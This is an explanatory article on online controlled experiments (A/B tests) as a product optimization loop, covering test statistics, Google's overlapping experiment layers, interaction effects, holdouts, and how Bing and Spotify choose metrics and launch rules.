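# Online Controlled Experiments as an Optimization Loop in Technology Products

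## How an online experiment works and how repeated tests form a loop

An online controlled experiment, or A/B test, is a randomized trial that a company runs on the users of a website, app or other software service. The company randomly assigns some users to the current version of the product (the control) and others to a changed version (the treatment), then compares the two groups' behavior on measures it chose beforehand. If the changed version does better, the company usually releases it to everyone. Search engines, shops, travel sites, social networks and streaming services test page layouts, ranking algorithms, loading speed and e-mails this way, and the largest run tens of thousands of tests or more a year.

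Companies randomize because ordinary usage records are weak evidence of cause and effect. Kohavi, Tang and Xu (2020), in *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of their textbook on online controlled experiments, give an example from Microsoft's Office 365, where subscribers who saw more error messages and crashes were less likely to cancel. Heavy users run into more errors and also cancel less, so the two are correlated although neither causes the other. Random assignment gives the group that gets a change and the group that doesn't nearly the same mix of heavy and light users, so the change is the most likely explanation for any difference between them too large to attribute to chance.

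### One test from start to finish

Suppose 5.0% of the visitors to an online shop buy something, and a designer proposes to show the delivery cost on the product page instead of at the checkout. When a visitor arrives, software runs the visitor's identifier through a hash function, a calculation whose output looks random but is always the same for the same input. The output determines whether the visitor sees the old page or the new one. A returning visitor therefore sees the same page each time, and one visitor's assignment doesn't help predict the next visitor's. The identifier is often a browser cookie, so a person who moves from a phone to a laptop may count as two people and see both pages.

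The two versions have to run at the same time, because comparing this week's treatment with last week's control would mix the effect of the page with that of a holiday or a sale. An even split gives the most precise result for a given number of users, but companies tend to start with far fewer people in the treatment in case something is broken. According to Google's *Improving Search with rigorous testing*, engineers usually turn on a change to the search engine for 0.1% of people at first.

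The shop's metric is the conversion rate, the share of visitors who buy. (A larger company would have an overall evaluation criterion, or OEC, which is the metric or weighted set of metrics it has agreed to improve through experiments.) After some days each group has 50,000 visitors, with 2,500 buyers in the control and 2,600 in the treatment. The estimated treatment effect is the treatment's average on the metric minus the control's, which is 5.2% − 5.0% = 0.2 percentage points, a relative gain of 4%.

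Another 100,000 visitors would have given a somewhat different figure. The standard error measures how far the luck of the draw typically pushes the measured difference from the true one. For two rates p_A and p_B, with n visitors in each group, it is

SE = √[ p_A(1 − p_A)/n + p_B(1 − p_B)/n ]

which here comes to √[(0.0475 + 0.0493)/50,000] ≈ 0.00139, or 0.14 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from −0.07 to +0.47 points. Zero lies inside it. The p-value, about 0.15, leads to the same verdict: if the new page made no difference at all, a gap at least this large in either direction would still turn up in 15% of such tests. By convention analysts call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05, and this one is not. The p-value is easy to misread as the chance that the change is useless. As Kohavi and Longbotham (2023),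 in *Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests*, explain, its calculation starts from the assumption that the change has no effect, so it cannot also be the probability of that assumption.

The formula treats each visitor as one independent observation. If the shop assigned visitors at random but measured purchases per session, a frequent visitor would contribute many related observations, and the simple standard error would be wrong. In such cases, analysts use other methods, such as the bootstrap, which estimates the error by repeatedly resampling the data.

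The failure to reach significance may say more about the test than about the page. Statistical power is the probability that an experiment detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. With 50,000 visitors per group and a true gain of 0.2 points, the shop's power is only about 30%, so it would miss a real improvement of this size seven times in ten. A common target is 80%. The number of users needed in each group is then

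n = 2 p̄(1 − p̄)(1.96 + 0.84)² / δ²

where p̄ is the average of the two rates (0.051), δ is the difference to detect (0.002), 1.96 comes from the 5% significance threshold and 0.84 from the 80% power. The answer is about 190,000 users per group, or 380,000 in all. A shop with 30,000 new visitors a day would need roughly 13 days. If the larger test again gave 5.0% against 5.2%, the standard error would be 0.07 points, the confidence interval would run from 0.06 to 0.34, and the p-value would be 0.005.

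Because the formula squares δ, detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many users. Kohavi, Tang and Xu say that improvements to a key metric are usually between 0.1% and 2%. Detecting a relative gain of 0.5% in the shop's 5% conversion rate, which would raise it to 5.025%, would take about 12 million users in each group. Adjusting for what users did before the test can reduce this number, but the need for so many users largely explains why this style of product development took hold at companies with very large audiences. Smaller sites often test anyway. Kohavi and Longbotham cite an evaluation of 115 published tests which suggested that most had too little statistical power.

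Low power also exaggerates the gains that reach significance. With 50,000 visitors per group, the shop's result is significant only if the measured gain exceeds 0.27 points. If the true gain is 0.2 points, a significant measured gain will therefore overstate it by at least a third. If the shop tested 1,000 changes with no effect at the 5% threshold, about 50 would give significant results. About 25 of those would be in the favorable direction, and these would be false positives, changes declared beneficial without any true benefit. The number rises if analysts search hundreds of metrics for one that moved, or check the results every morning and stop on the first day they show a significant gain, unless they correct for the extra chances of a false positive.

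All this assumes that the testing system works correctly, and often it does not. In an A/A test, engineers give both groups the identical product. About 5% of such tests should show a statistically significant difference by chance, and a very different share points to a fault. A/A tests exposed hundreds of invalid experiments at Microsoft, according to *The Surprising Power of Online Experiments* (Kohavi and Thomke, 2017). Engineers can also check how many users are in each group. If 100,000 visitors who should be split evenly divide into 50,600 and 49,400, something other than chance has probably removed users from one group, because chance would produce an imbalance that large in fewer than two tests in 10,000. Other problems are harder to detect from user counts. In a marketplace or an ad auction, what the treatment group buys or bids changes what is left for the control group, so the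 difference between the groups no longer equals the effect of giving the change to everyone.

The last step is to decide whether to release the tested change to everyone, following a launch rule that may be written or customary. The shop might ship the page if conversion rises significantly and loading time grows by less than 1%. Loading time is a guardrail metric here, meaning one that a change must not worsen beyond a set limit. Under this rule, the shop would not ship the page based on the small test, but would ship the same page based on the large one if loading time stayed within the limit.

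Companies use more judgment in real launch decisions. Google says that experienced engineers and data scientists review every proposed change to search, and that it does not launch a change if they cannot show that it makes things better. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, who agreed that estimated effects are one of several inputs to a launch decision, along with costs and benefits that the metrics leave out. Companies sometimes launch changes despite negative results. Bing, Microsoft's search engine, released changes to its ads in monthly packages, and Kohavi, Tang and Xu note that the team knew some of the changes were negative but shipped them because of legal requirements or limits on space.

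### From one test to a loop

Once the shop has shipped the new product page, that page's 5.2% rate becomes the new baseline. The shop then tests its next proposal, such as larger photographs, against this page, which already shows the delivery cost. Kohavi and Thomke call the control the "champion" and the treatment the "challenger", and a challenger that wins becomes the champion for later tests. This repeated cycle is the experimentation loop, and it has four parts: proposals, measurement, the launch rule and the new baseline.

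Employees have proposed most of the ideas, and their judgment of which ones deserve a test limits what the loop can find. In 2012 someone at Bing suggested lengthening ad headlines by moving the first line of the text up into the title. Managers gave the idea low priority, and it sat among hundreds of others for more than six months until an engineer noticed how little code it needed and ran a test. Within hours, revenue was so high that it set off an alarm meant for bugs such as double billing. The change had in fact raised revenue by 12%, worth over $100 million a year in the United States alone, without significantly harming the main measures of user experience. Kohavi, Tang and Xu stress that a simple change at Bing has so large an effect only once every few years.

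Teams also draw new proposals from earlier results. In 2008 Microsoft tested a version of its MSN home page that opened the Hotmail link in a new tab, with about 900,000 users in the United Kingdom. Clicks on the home page rose by 8.9% among users who opened Hotmail. Few sites opened links that way, so Microsoft released the change only in the UK, repeated the test in 2010 with 2.7 million Americans, and then rolled it out worldwide. It next tested opening searches from MSN in a new tab, with more than 12 million users, and clicks per user rose by 5%. *A/B Testing* (Quin, Weyns and colleagues, 2023), a review of 141 research papers, found that designing the next test was among the main uses of test results, along with choosing features, rolling them out and developing them further. The review covers academic literature, so it is evidence that the pattern is common in published work, but weak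 evidence of how often it occurs inside companies.

The speed of the loop depends mainly on how long it takes to measure a result. Sigerson and colleagues say a test typically lasts between three days and three months, depending on how often people use the product. A social network may get a result within a week, while a travel site has to wait for people to book. A team running two-week tests one after another could complete the loop at most 26 times a year. Companies reach the counts in the tens of thousands only by running many tests at the same time, often on the same users.

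The launch rule uses measurements to decide which changes to keep. That decision depends on the metrics in the rule and anything else the reviewers consider. If larger photographs raised sales but also irritated visitors in a way that nobody recorded, they would still pass.

The last part, the new baseline, makes gains accumulate. Bing's relevance team, several hundred people who work on the quality of search results, was asked to raise a single metric by 2% a year, and it measured progress by adding up the treatment effects of everything it shipped. Since it ran thousands of treatments, some of which would look good by luck, the team counted only the effect measured in a fresh "certification" test of the finished change. This removes most of the exaggeration that comes from picking winners. Adding up the effects still assumes that each change has the same effect combined with the others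 as it has alone, and the certification tests don't check that assumption. To compare today's product with that of a year ago, a company needs a holdout, a group of users whom it keeps on an older version, because no single test in the series makes that comparison.

Outsiders would find it hard to establish how much the accumulated steps are worth. Kohavi and Thomke say that the dozens of revenue-related changes Bing found each month together raised revenue per search by 10% to 25% a year. Kohavi led experimentation at Microsoft when he wrote this, and the article gives no holdout figure that would separate the effect of the tested changes from everything else that affected Bing's revenue.

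### How the practice spread

Amazon was among the first companies to test this way. The textbook chapter *A/B Testing* reports that in 1998 Greg Linden, an early Amazon engineer, wanted to recommend products based on what a customer had already put in the shopping cart. A senior vice-president of marketing feared that this would distract people from paying and forbade further work on it. Linden ran an experiment anyway, and the recommendations won by such a wide margin that Amazon launched them. According to later accounts, Google ran its first test in about 2000.

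For most of the following decade, infrastructure limited how many tests organizations could run. Kohavi and Longbotham describe organizations as typically growing from about 10 tests a year to 50, then 250, then thousands. At Bing, the number rose sharply after engineers made it possible to include one user in several experiments at once. By 2017, Amazon, Booking.com, Facebook, Google and Microsoft were each running more than 10,000 tests a year.

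In 2018, representatives of thirteen organizations met for the first Practical Online Controlled Experiments Summit. Together, these organizations had tested over 100,000 treatments in a year, according to the paper that came out of the summit (Gupta et al., 2019). Most of their experiments lasted two weeks or less.

Newer figures come from the companies themselves. The longest public series is for Google's search engine. Search Engine Land's *Google launched more than 1,600 new changes in search last year* records the numbers for 2016, and Google has since published others. Sigerson and colleagues collected statements about Booking.com, Microsoft and Meta (Facebook's owner) from earlier publications.

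| Organization | Year | Experiments on live users | Launches | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Search | 2016 | 9,800 | 1,653 | Search Engine Land |
| Google Search | 2019 | more than 17,000 | about 3,600 | Google |
| Google Search | 2023 | 16,871 | 4,781 | Google |
| Booking.com | published 2020 | more than 25,000 a year | not given | Sigerson and colleagues |
| Meta | published 2024 | "hundreds of thousands" a year | not given | Sigerson and colleagues |
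| Microsoft | published 2025 | about 100,000 a year | not given | Sigerson and colleagues |

These numbers don't all count the same thing. Google also advertises "over 700,000 experiments" for 2023, but most of those were quality ratings by hired evaluators, with no random assignment of users. The summit counted treatments, and one experiment may have several, while Microsoft counts tests. Even so, Microsoft alone now claims about as many tests in a year as the thirteen organizations together reported treatments in 2018. But Google Search ran slightly fewer live experiments in 2023 than in 2019, though it launched about a third more changes.

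Each of these launches changed the product on which later tests ran. Does this cycle learn the way a learning algorithm does, or is it only a series of separate decisions? And does it select product behavior that no engineer designed, because that behavior happened to improve the metrics in the launch rule?

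## Google: overlapping experiments and combinations nobody tested

Google Search reported running 16,871 live experiments in 2023, which no company could do if each user took part in only one at a time. By 2010 Google had solved this problem by letting experiments overlap, and many large companies now do the same. Overlapping makes the experimentation loop much faster, but a company may launch two changes together after measuring each only separately.

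### Running out of users

Google's earlier system put each search in at most one experiment. Tang, Agarwal and colleagues (2010) explained in *Overlapping Experiment Infrastructure* that this limited how many ideas Google's engineers could test. Suppose a site has 10 million users in a two-week period, and each test needs 380,000 of them, as in the earlier online shop example. If no user can be in two tests, the site can run 26 tests at a time, or about 680 a year.

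Allocating users one experiment at a time can also bias the results. According to *Interaction effects in online experimentation* (2023), the users one experiment takes may differ from those left for the next. For example, if an early experiment took everyone who searches in Japanese, a later one would have none of those users.

The factorial design, an older statistical method for testing several changes on the same people, assigns users to every possible combination of the changes. This works for two or three changes, but ten changes with two versions each make 1,024 combinations, and each further change doubles the number. Some combinations would also produce broken pages.

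### Parameters, layers and domains

In Tang and colleagues' solution, the programs that answer a search read hundreds of parameters, such as the background color behind the ads or the weight that the ranking formula gives to a page's age. Each parameter has a default value, and an experiment changes one or more of these values for some of the traffic. Engineers specify the values and the share of traffic in data files, so they can often set up a test without releasing new code.

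The engineers then divide the parameters into groups called layers. Parameters that might conflict go into the same layer, and those that should work independently can go into different ones. A user can be in at most one experiment in each layer, so with ten layers, the site with 10 million users would have room for 260 tests at a time instead of 26.

For this to work, a user's group in one layer must not help predict their group in another. The system therefore hashes the user's cookie together with the name of the layer and uses the result to choose one of 1,000 buckets, so the same cookie gets unrelated bucket numbers in different layers.

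Here is what might happen to one search for "garden chairs" (the tests and numbers are invented):

| Layer | User's bucket | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| Page design | 412 | A yellow background behind the ads, which buckets 400–419 receive as a treatment |
| Ranking of results | 87 | The default ranking, because no experiment uses this bucket |
| Choice of ads | 655 | The default choice, as part of the control group for a new ad model |

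The system combines the three sets of values, builds the page and records which experiments applied. To evaluate the yellow background, analysts compare buckets 400–419 with a control group from the same layer, say buckets 420–439. Both groups contain nearly the same share of people assigned to a new ranking formula or ad model. If the ranking formula raises clicks by the same amount whatever the background color, it raises them equally in both groups, so the difference still gives the effect of the background.

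Some experiments don't fit into one layer, such as a complete redesign that might change the page, the ranking and the ads together. For these, Google used domains, which are portions of the traffic, each with its own arrangement of layers. One domain might hold 10% of users and allow a single experiment to change any parameter, while the other 90% are in overlapping experiments.

Engineers use launch layers to move a feature from a successful test to full release. A launch layer covers all the traffic and changes a parameter's default value. If the yellow background wins, engineers can make it the default for 1% of users, then 10%, then 50%, and watch for trouble at each step. An ordinary experiment can still override the new default for its own users, so testing continues during the launch. Once everyone has the yellow background, the engineers make it the permanent default and remove the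 launch layer. Groups in a launch layer are usually larger than those in ordinary tests, which makes it easier to see whether two new features work badly together.

Google paired the layers with software for choosing the size of a test. In a post announcing the paper, O'Brien and Tang (2011) said engineers could see summary results within hours of setting up an experiment.

### When two effects do not add up

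Overlapping experiments can create an enormous number of versions of a product. In 2013 Bing's engineers estimated that a user in 15 concurrent experiments with five variants each saw one of 5¹⁵, or about 30 billion, possible versions of the search engine. By the end of 2016, according to Dmitriev's slides *A/B Testing at Scale*, Bing was running 300 to 500 experiments at any time, and each user was in more than 30 of them. Even with only two variants per experiment, that makes over a billion versions. If Bing had 100 million users, at least nine in ten of those versions would have no users. Bing's analysts could measure the average effect of each change across the combinations users received, but they couldn't measure the effects of most individual combinations.

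This average is a good guide unless the changes interact, meaning that their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. Jeng (2023), in Microsoft's *A/B Interactions*, gives the example of one test that turns the text of an ad red and another that turns its background red. Suppose these are the shares of people who click:

| | Black text | Red text |
|---|---|---|
| Grey background | 5.0% | 5.3% |
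| Red background | 5.4% | 0.5% |

Red text alone adds 0.3 percentage points and a red background alone adds 0.4. If the effects added up, an ad with both would get 5.7%, but it gets 0.5% because people can't read red text on a red background. The interaction is therefore 0.5 − 5.7 = −5.2 percentage points.

The measured effects depend on the size of the two tests. If each change goes to half of the users, half of the people with red text also have a red background. For them, red text lowers the click rate from 5.4% to 0.5%, a loss of 4.9 points. The average effect of red text is then (0.3 − 4.9)/2 = −2.3 points, and the company would reject a change that works well alone. If each change goes to only 1% of users, only 1% of the people with red text also have the red background, and the measured effect of red text is about +0.25 points. The red background also tests well, so both teams would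 want to launch their changes.

Google's layers would prevent users from seeing both colors together during the tests, since both belong in the page-design layer. This protects users, but it also leaves Google without evidence that the changes conflict. Both tests could succeed, and Google would discover the problem only if it launched one color and then retested the other, or if it noticed clicks falling while ramping up the launch.

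Companies therefore keep some experiments apart and also check for interactions. According to Spotify's *metric interaction effects*, the company gives tests on the same part of the app separate groups of users, and it checks other overlapping tests afterwards if their results look odd. Dmitriev describes the same approach at Bing, which kept apart experiments it suspected of interacting and automatically checked every pair of experiments each night.

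With a thousand experiments, such a check covers 1,000 × 999/2 = 499,500 pairs. At the usual 5% threshold, about 25,000 of them would appear to interact on any given metric by chance, so analysts need a much stricter threshold, which would miss more of the small interactions. Interactions are also harder to detect than treatment effects because the estimate combines four group averages, each from about a quarter of the users. Its standard error is twice that of a treatment effect estimated from the same users. The shop that needed 380,000 visitors to detect an effect of 0.2 percentage points would need about 1.5 million to detect an interaction of that size, and about 6 million to detect an interaction half that size.

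### How often tests interact

The broadest evidence comes from Jeng's study of four Microsoft products that don't isolate tests from each other. Each ran hundreds of tests a day on millions of users. For one day per product, he checked every pair of tests on every metric to see whether the effect of one test depended on the user's group in the other. After correcting for the hundreds of thousands of comparisons, he found no interactions in three of the products. In the fourth, about 1 in 50,000 combinations of a test pair and a metric showed an interaction. He checked these by hand and found no change that was significantly good in one group and significantly bad in the other.

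Jeng says the study could have missed small interactions, such as a change that adds 10% in one group and 11% in the other. He argues that this rarely matters because most tests at Microsoft only have to show whether to ship a feature. That is reasonable for a single launch decision, but small interactions matter more to a company that adds up the effects of everything it has launched.

Tests on the same activity can interact strongly. Ye, Zhang and colleagues, in *Deep-Learning-Based Causal Inference for Large-Scale Combinatorial Experiments*, studied three tests on a large video platform, each with a new recommendation algorithm for a different page of the app. The platform assigned users independently in each test, so the researchers could observe all eight combinations, with about 258,000 users in each. They predicted the effect of each pair of changes by adding the two separate effects,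 which they describe as the usual practice on large platforms. The predictions were wrong by 30% on average.

In the best pair, one change alone raised daily screen time by 0.76% and the other by 1.09%. Together they raised it by 2.30%, about a quarter more than the sum of their separate effects. (Ye and colleagues rescaled these percentages to protect the platform's data, but the ratio still holds.) All three changes together raised it by 2.12%, which was not significantly different from the best pair, so there was no evidence that the third change was worth adding.

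*Multi-Experiment Analysis* (Hosseini, 2026) gives a newer example from LinkedIn. A product team tested five versions of the text on a subscription sales page and, in a separate experiment, three layouts of the page. The best text raised a transformed measure of conversion by 62.3% with the old layout, and the best layout raised it by 48.6% with the old text. Together they raised it by 96.0%, less than the sum of 110.9%. The ordinary analysis of the layout test had given a gain of only 26.2%, because it averaged over all five versions of the text, most of which LinkedIn would never launch.

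LinkedIn launched the best text with the best layout. The two ordinary analyses had already pointed to the same text and layout, although Hosseini presents the decision as requiring the joint analysis. The interaction changed the estimated gain but not the choice, which fits Jeng's argument.

One test can also change who takes part in another. Hosseini reports two notification tests at LinkedIn in which 96% of the first test's control group never entered the second, compared with 79% of its treatment group. In another case, a technical migration affected pages that dozens of experiments shared, and the analysis found no important interactions. Employees run Hosseini's tool when they suspect a problem or need a joint estimate, so these cases can't show how common interactions are. Hosseini writes that most interactions are small, citing earlier publications.

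The studies suggest that interactions are rare overall but much more likely between large changes that affect the same activity. Most tested changes barely move the metrics, so any two of them usually interact little. (Later sections cover how often ideas succeed, and changes that help only in combination.) The finished product depends on how often launched changes interact, and companies choose those changes because they have effects. Jeng's figure of 1 in 50,000 covers everything under test, so it probably understates the interaction rate among launched changes.

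### From pairs to the whole product

Even if few pairs interact, that doesn't guarantee that a combination of a hundred changes is safe. One good reason for confidence is that each turn of the loop starts from a new baseline. When a company tests a change in December, it measures the effect on a product that already contains everything launched before, so the test should reveal a bad clash with something from March. This process mainly misses combinations of changes that are tested and launched at about the same time.

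But the December test doesn't show whether the March change is still worth having. It may have become useless, or even harmful, as the rest of the product changed. To find out, the company would have to remove it for some users and measure the effect, which the ordinary loop doesn't require.

Small interactions can also add up if they tend to go in the same direction. Suppose a company tests 100 changes during the same period, each raises the time people spend in an app by 0.1%, and the company launches them all. The separate effects sum to 10%, but the changes form 4,950 pairs. If each pair reduces the joint effect by an average of only 0.001%, far too little to detect, the total loss is about 5%, or half of the expected gain. If the interactions are equally likely to be positive and negative, they will mostly cancel. A shared direction is plausible when changes compete for something limited,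 such as a person's free time. But the best pair on the video platform had a joint effect larger than the sum of its separate effects, and Ye and colleagues found diminishing returns in some user groups and increasing returns in others.

Checks on pairs also miss problems that appear only when three changes are combined. Two extra banners might fit above the search results on a phone, while a third would push the first result off the screen. A thousand experiments have about 166 million groups of three, so no company could check them all.

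Harm can build up even when changes don't interact. The shop's launch rule allowed a change if it increased loading time by less than 1%. If the shop launched 50 changes that each increased loading time by 0.9%, every change would pass, but together they would increase loading time by more than 50%.

A global holdout, a group of users who get none of the company's launches for some months, can detect all of these problems. Suppose a shop with 10 million customers holds out 10% of them, and 5% of customers buy something. The 95% margin of error on the comparison with everyone else would be about 0.9% of the purchase rate. If the gains from the separate tests added up to 10%, the shop could easily tell whether it had really gained 10% or 5%. Interactions would explain only part of any shortfall, because selecting the winning tests also exaggerates their measured gains.

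According to Dmitriev, Bing kept 10% of eligible users in a global holdout of this kind, which it changed once a year, and the other 90% were in experiments. He doesn't report what the comparison showed. Managers on the video platform ran a similar check at the end by testing the combined changes against the old version.

Holdouts also have drawbacks. A tenth of the users miss a year of improvements, and engineers have to keep the old version working. People who delete their cookies or change phones may move between the groups, which makes the difference look smaller. If the total is disappointing, engineers can't tell from the holdout which of the hundred changes caused it.

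### Google's experiments on whole machines

Google now runs a version of the same process on its own computers. Vaish and Chen (2026), in *How Google Does It*, describe experiments on the software underneath its products, such as operating systems, compilers and the programs that manage memory. Most improvements of this kind are smaller than 1%, but Google expects a long series of them to add up to large savings.

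These experiments assign whole machines to the treatment or the control. Every program on a treatment machine runs with the change, because a change that frees memory for one program may speed up or slow down the others. Assigning users or single programs would miss these effects. Dmitriev gives an example from experiments on users. A treatment that leaks memory slows a server for both groups, so the comparison shows no difference.

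Google divides its machines into 1% subsets, with the same mix of hardware generations in every data-center cluster, and picks one subset for the treatment and another for the control. When the machine types didn't match in just two clusters, the results were off by 0.2% to 0.3%, enough to ruin a test of a 0.5% improvement. Google also runs A/A tests to learn how much the measurements vary from day to day, and it rolls out only changes whose effects are clearly larger than that. The main metric is how much work a program completes, such as the number of searches a server answers per second, but Google rejects any change that causes more crashes, even if it makes the program faster.

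If each machine could be in only one experiment, 100 subsets would allow 50 experiments at a time, and Google would face a limit like the one it had with users before 2010. Vaish and Chen don't say whether the machine experiments overlap, and they don't discuss the layers that Google Search uses to assign users to experiments.

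## Bing: choosing the number to optimize

Google can judge an experiment on its machines by how much work a program completes. Experiments on a search engine's users have no such obvious measure, and a company that chooses the wrong one can make its product worse through a series of tests that succeed by that measure.

*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a Bing experiment in which a bug gave people very poor search results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user by more than 30%. Bing's executives had two main long-term goals, a larger share of web searches and more revenue per search, and the broken version appeared to advance both.

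People who don't find what they want search again, which adds queries. They also click on more ads, because the ads look more useful beside bad results. The two reported increases suggest that revenue per query rose by about 18% (1.30/1.10), so the extra searches account for only part of the extra revenue. Kohavi and colleagues compare these gains to those of a shop that raises its prices, which takes in more money at first but loses customers to competitors over time. A short test ends before many users have left.

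A long series of changes that each made search results slightly worse would be much harder to notice than a bug this severe, and Bing would have shipped those changes under a launch rule that used only queries and revenue.

### Splitting the query count

Query share is the number of distinct queries on Bing in a month divided by the number on all search engines. Microsoft could easily count only its own queries, so Kohavi and colleagues split that number into three factors:

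monthly queries = users × sessions per user × queries per session

A session begins with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. With invented figures, three versions of a search engine might compare like this:

| Version | Users | Sessions per user | Queries per session | Monthly queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 100,000 | 10.0 | 2.0 | 2,000,000 |
| Worse results | 100,000 | 10.0 | 2.2 | 2,200,000 |
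| Better results | 100,000 | 10.2 | 1.9 | 1,938,000 |

The design of the experiment fixes the number of users in each group, so the test can't show whether a change would attract more people. Sessions per user should rise, because satisfied people come back more often. Queries per session should usually fall, because someone who finds the answer quickly doesn't need to search again. But queries per session also falls when people give up, so a fall is good only if they finished their task. Queries per task would be a better measure, but it is hard to tell from a log where one task ends and the next begins.

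In the table, better results reduce total queries by 3% and worse results increase them by 10%, so a company that maximized the total would choose the worse version. Kohavi and colleagues recommend increasing sessions per user instead, and Bing made this metric a key part of its OEC.

Kohavi and colleagues argue for sessions per user mostly from how satisfied people behave. They don't report sessions per user for the bug, so it is good evidence that queries and revenue can mislead, but not that sessions per user would have led to the right conclusion. A user who gave up and tried again later in the day would even have added a session. They also say they assume a better experience will eventually bring in more users, since a controlled experiment can't measure this.

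The same mistake can affect how a search engine advertises itself. If it bids more for ads whose visitors make many queries, it may be paying for people who landed on a mediocre results page and had to keep searching.

### An OEC with guardrails

According to *Introduction and Motivation*, an OEC must be measurable during a test, and there must be reason to believe that improving it causes long-term success. Profit is a poor choice because a company can increase it temporarily by raising prices. Bing could similarly increase revenue by covering the page with ads, so its OEC weighs revenue against sessions per user and several other measures.

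Guardrail metrics, such as loading time and software crashes, limit what the company will give up for a better OEC.

If Δ₁, Δ₂ and so on are the percentage treatment effects on the metrics in the OEC, and w₁, w₂ and so on are their weights, the score of a change is

score = w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ + … + wₘΔₘ

The company launches the change if the score is significantly above zero and every guardrail k satisfies

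Gₖ ≥ −τₖ

where Gₖ is the percentage change in the guardrail, with a negative number meaning harm, and τₖ is the largest loss the company will tolerate. The test only estimates Gₖ, so a careful company requires the lower end of its confidence interval to lie above −τₖ.

Bing faced a decision of this kind when it considered letting advertisers add links to particular pages of their sites. Kohavi (2013), in *Large Scale Experimentation at Bing*, reports that the links raised revenue but worsened user metrics, probably because the ads became taller and took up more of the page. The figures below are invented, but they show how the rule would work in such a case:

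| Metric | Role | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue per user | Weight 1 | +3.0% | +2.0% |
| Sessions per user | Weight 5 | −0.2% | 0.0% |
| Score | Must be above zero | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| Share of searches that succeed | Guardrail, limit −0.3% | −0.5% (interval −0.7 to −0.3) | −0.05% (interval −0.25 to +0.15) |

Both versions have the same score. If both scores are statistically significant, the company rejects the first version because of the guardrail and ships the revised one.

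If the share of successful searches were a third term in the score, with a weight of 2, the first version would score 3.0 − 1.0 − 1.0 = +1.0, and the company would launch it. In a weighted sum, a large enough gain in revenue can outweigh any loss in the other metrics. Under the weights in the table, a change that raised revenue by 30%, as the bug did, would get a positive score unless sessions per user fell by at least 6%.

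The team at Bing kept the links and showed fewer ads per query, which offset the extra space the links took up. Revenue still rose, by more than $50 million a year according to Kohavi and Thomke, and user metrics didn't get worse.

Judged by revenue alone, the long ad headlines were a smaller success than the bug. They waited more than six months for a test and then raised revenue by 12%. Bing could launch them with some confidence because engineers repeated the experiment several times over a long period and the main user metrics stayed roughly flat, meaning they did not fall significantly. The published accounts don't give the smallest loss the tests could have detected, so it is unclear how reassuring this result is.

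### Choosing and checking metrics

*Online Controlled Experiments at Large Scale* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2013) reports that by 2013 Bing was running more than 200 experiments at once, and that the number had been growing exponentially. Managers can't discuss that many tests at length, so decisions depend heavily on the metrics. Bing's software also used the metrics while tests were running, e-mailing the owners of tests that were doing badly and automatically stopping those that severely harmed key metrics.

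By 2017 Bing's employees had created more than 6,000 metrics for their experiments, and most would make bad targets. *Measuring Metrics* (Dmitriev and Wu, 2016) gives a superficially reasonable example, which counts a search as successful if the user clicks on a result and stays there for more than 30 seconds. A search for the time in Rome counts as a failure if the user reads the answer on the results page and doesn't click, so measured success would fall if Bing added more answers of this kind.

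Bing checks a proposed metric by calculating it for old experiments. For one collection of these, each experiment's owner and a panel of experts judge whether the change was good or bad for users, based on metrics, user studies and feedback. If they relied on existing metrics alone, they could never use a new metric to find mistakes in the old ones. They also can't count every launched change as good, because Bing launches some that have no effect on users and others as steps towards something bigger. The panel chooses unusually interesting experiments, so analysts also try the metric on a random sample of recent ones.

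A good metric is sensitive, meaning that it often moves significantly when a change has a real effect, and it moves in the right direction. Suppose a company has 100 labelled experiments. Metric A moves significantly in 60 of them and agrees with the label in 42 of those. Metric B moves significantly in only 20 but agrees with the label in 19. Metric A is much more sensitive, but it is wrong 30% of the time when it moves, compared with 5% for B. A team using B would make few mistakes, but most of its tests would be inconclusive. Running them longer may not help much. Kohavi and colleagues found in 2012 that for several of Bing's key metrics, the confidence interval around the percentage effect didn't shrink as a test went on.

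A metric also has to be hard to game, especially when employees have a target for it, as Bing's relevance team did with its 2% a year. Most ideas at Bing fail, but the team's certification tests largely prevent useless changes that had good luck from counting towards the target. (A little exaggeration remains if the team drops changes that do badly in certification and keeps those that are lucky twice.)

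Certification does not protect against a metric that really does rise, but for a bad reason. If the team had targeted queries per user, it could have repeatedly certified the bug's effect.

Analysts can also mislead themselves by choosing the metric after the test. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) simulates a feature that affects none of three metrics. If the analyst reported whichever metric looked best at the end, the feature passed in about 14% of simulated tests. If the analyst also checked five times and stopped at the first significant result, it passed in 37%. A stricter threshold for each of the three metrics lowered the rate to 4.5%, but the chance of detecting a real effect was 65%, compared with 79% for a test of one metric chosen in advance.

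### Launch rules with several metrics

Some companies do without a single score. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, argue that one OEC may not be enough for a large company with a varied business, and that experimenters may struggle to understand a complicated one. At Spotify, a test meant to increase music listening might have minutes of music as its success metric and minutes of podcasts as a guardrail, so that music doesn't gain at the expense of podcasts. The company's software recommends a launch if

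- at least one success metric improves significantly,
- every guardrail test confirms that any loss is within the limit,
- no metric gets significantly worse, including the share of users whose app crashes, and
- the checks on the experiment itself find no fault.

In *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner*, Schultzberg (2026) explains that each extra success metric gives a useless change another chance to win by luck, so Spotify divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of success metrics. Spotify leaves guardrails out of this count because a change has to pass all of them, so an extra one can only make a launch less likely. With two success metrics and ten guardrails, the threshold is 0.05/2 = 0.025, whereas dividing by all twelve metrics would give about 0.004.

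Each added guardrail instead increases the risk of blocking a good change, unless the company also runs larger tests. Suppose a change harms nothing, and each of ten independent guardrail tests has an 80% chance of confirming this. The change passes all ten only 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11% of the time. Raising that to 80% requires each test to have a power of about 98%, which takes many more users.

Schultzberg treats a launch as correct if a success metric truly improved, even if a guardrail test wrongly found no serious harm. Someone who listens mainly to podcasts might disagree if the missed harm was to podcast listening. With a 5% threshold, though, the rule lets a loss at or beyond the limit pass its guardrail test at most 5% of the time.

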